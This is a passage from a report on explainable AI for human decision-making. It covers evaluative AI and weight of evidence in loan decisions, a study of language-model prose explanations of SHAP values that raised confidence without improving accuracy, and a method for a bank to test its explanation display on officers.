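Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a bigger change, which he calls evaluative AI. Most systems recommend an answer and then justify it. In evaluative AI, the person chooses which possible answers to consider, and the system supplies evidence for and against each. It may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. A loan officer would open the file without seeing 0.70 and could ask for the evidence for and against refusal, then for and against approval.

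*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes evaluative AI as a way to reframe explanations so that they help people criticise their own judgement instead of defending the machine's.

*From Evidence to Decision* tests a version built on "weight of evidence", which measures how strongly a fact *e* favours a hypothesis *h* over its opposite:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

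Suppose that 35% of borrowers who failed to repay had a recent default on their record, compared with 5% of those who repaid. A default is seven times as common in the first group, so its weight is log 7, or 1.95, in favour of refusal. If 30% of those who failed to repay had a long tenancy, compared with 60% of those who repaid, a long tenancy has a weight of −0.69 and counts against refusal. The weight compares the two answers the officer is choosing between, whereas a SHAP value measures a distance from an average score.

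In two experiments, people using this approach made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation with an explanation. They over-relied less but under-relied slightly more. They under-relied much less than people who got an explanation without a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), in its review of earlier work, adds that the better decisions did not take longer.

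This is encouraging, but the comparison was with recommendations that came with explanations. If those explanations had increased over-reliance, a plain recommendation might have done just as well. Withholding the recommendation is also a disadvantage when the model is more accurate than the person. The factory inspectors who saw only a score lost accuracy by overruling a very good model, and inspectors with no score would have had even less chance to benefit from it.

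The framework that *An Empirical Examination* describes also has a practical weakness, because it shows evidence only when the user asks for it. An officer who leans towards refusal could ask only for the evidence that supports refusal. Showing both sides at once would prevent this, but would give the officer more to read on every file.

### Rewriting attributions as prose

Many developers now use language models to turn SHAP values into a few sentences, reasonably assuming that most people would rather read prose than a chart. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text helps its readers. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people without technical training. The results are therefore a reason for caution, but only indirect evidence of how the text affects people.

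The underlying model forecast a household's weekly electricity use. The two language models wrote descriptions of its forecasts for 60 weeks, then made 2,730 judgements across five experiments, with and without those descriptions. In both conditions they had the inputs, the forecast and the SHAP values, except where marked otherwise in the table.

| Task | Right without prose | Right with prose |
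|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict the effect of changing an input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after five worked examples (prose in the examples only) | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the improvements was statistically significant, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Only the last result is clear. To make forecasts unreliable, the researchers altered the record of past consumption so that cold weeks looked low and warm weeks looked high. The prose described the resulting SHAP values fluently and did not make readers more suspicious. Readers given prose were more likely to call any forecast reliable, so they judged reliable forecasts slightly better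 and unreliable ones much worse.

The second experiment also included a placebo, a description written for a different week. On a scale of 1 to 5, confidence averaged 3.81 without prose, 3.95 with the right description and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. The difference between the two descriptions was not significant, but the placebo's increase over no prose narrowly missed significance, and all the increases are small. In the first experiment, adding prose to the SHAP values did not significantly raise confidence.

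The nearest evidence from people is the blood-product study, in which doctors moved furthest towards the advice, rightly or wrongly, when SHAP values came with a clinical interpretation. Organisations are most likely to adopt prose as a remedy because it is easy to produce and pleasant to read, but it has the weakest case of the remedies discussed here. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning, before any description, when a case looks unlike the model's training data. The red warning about the oddly designed apartment worked in much the same way.

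### How an organisation can test its own display

These results come from tasks involving mazes, meals and reviews, so a bank can't be sure that any of them apply to its own officers. It can find out at moderate cost by testing its officers on closed applications, where mistakes harm nobody.

1. Start with a few officers who see the file and score but no chart. If they already do nearly as well as anyone could with that information, stop there.

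2. Assign officers at random to three groups. One sees the score alone, one sees the score and the real chart, and one sees the score with a placebo chart that looks the same but has bars of random length. Explain the placebo to everyone afterwards, so that nobody takes a false lesson back to work.

3. Have officers record a first judgement before the score appears in half of the cases, chosen at random. Comparing the two halves shows whether recording a judgement changes how officers respond to the score.

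4. Include cases where the model is known to be wrong. A borrower who unexpectedly repaid doesn't prove that the score was wrong, and applicants whom the bank refused have no repayment record at all. It is better to plant errors that an officer could find, such as another person's default, and count how often each group catches them.

5. Ask for the main reason for each decision, and give some officers the same file without the default, to see whether the chart changes decisions or only the reasons officers write.

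The fourth step determines the size of the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 50% to 60%, the bank needs about 385 cases with wrong advice in each group, and more if each officer reviews many of them. If the model is wrong about one case in five, each group needs over 1,900 cases in total. Planting extra errors reduces this number, but officers who see too many errors will start to distrust the model and stop working as they normally do. A bank that can't review so many cases should at least report how large an effect it could have missed.

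The bank can also use the results from the three groups to decide what to do next. If the real chart and the placebo improve decisions equally, officers are probably benefiting from a second look, and a reminder to reread the file might help as much. If only the real chart helps them catch planted errors, its content is useful and the bank should make those records quicker to open. If the chart raises confidence equally in right and wrong decisions, the bank should remove it from the screen where officers decide, even if they say they like it.
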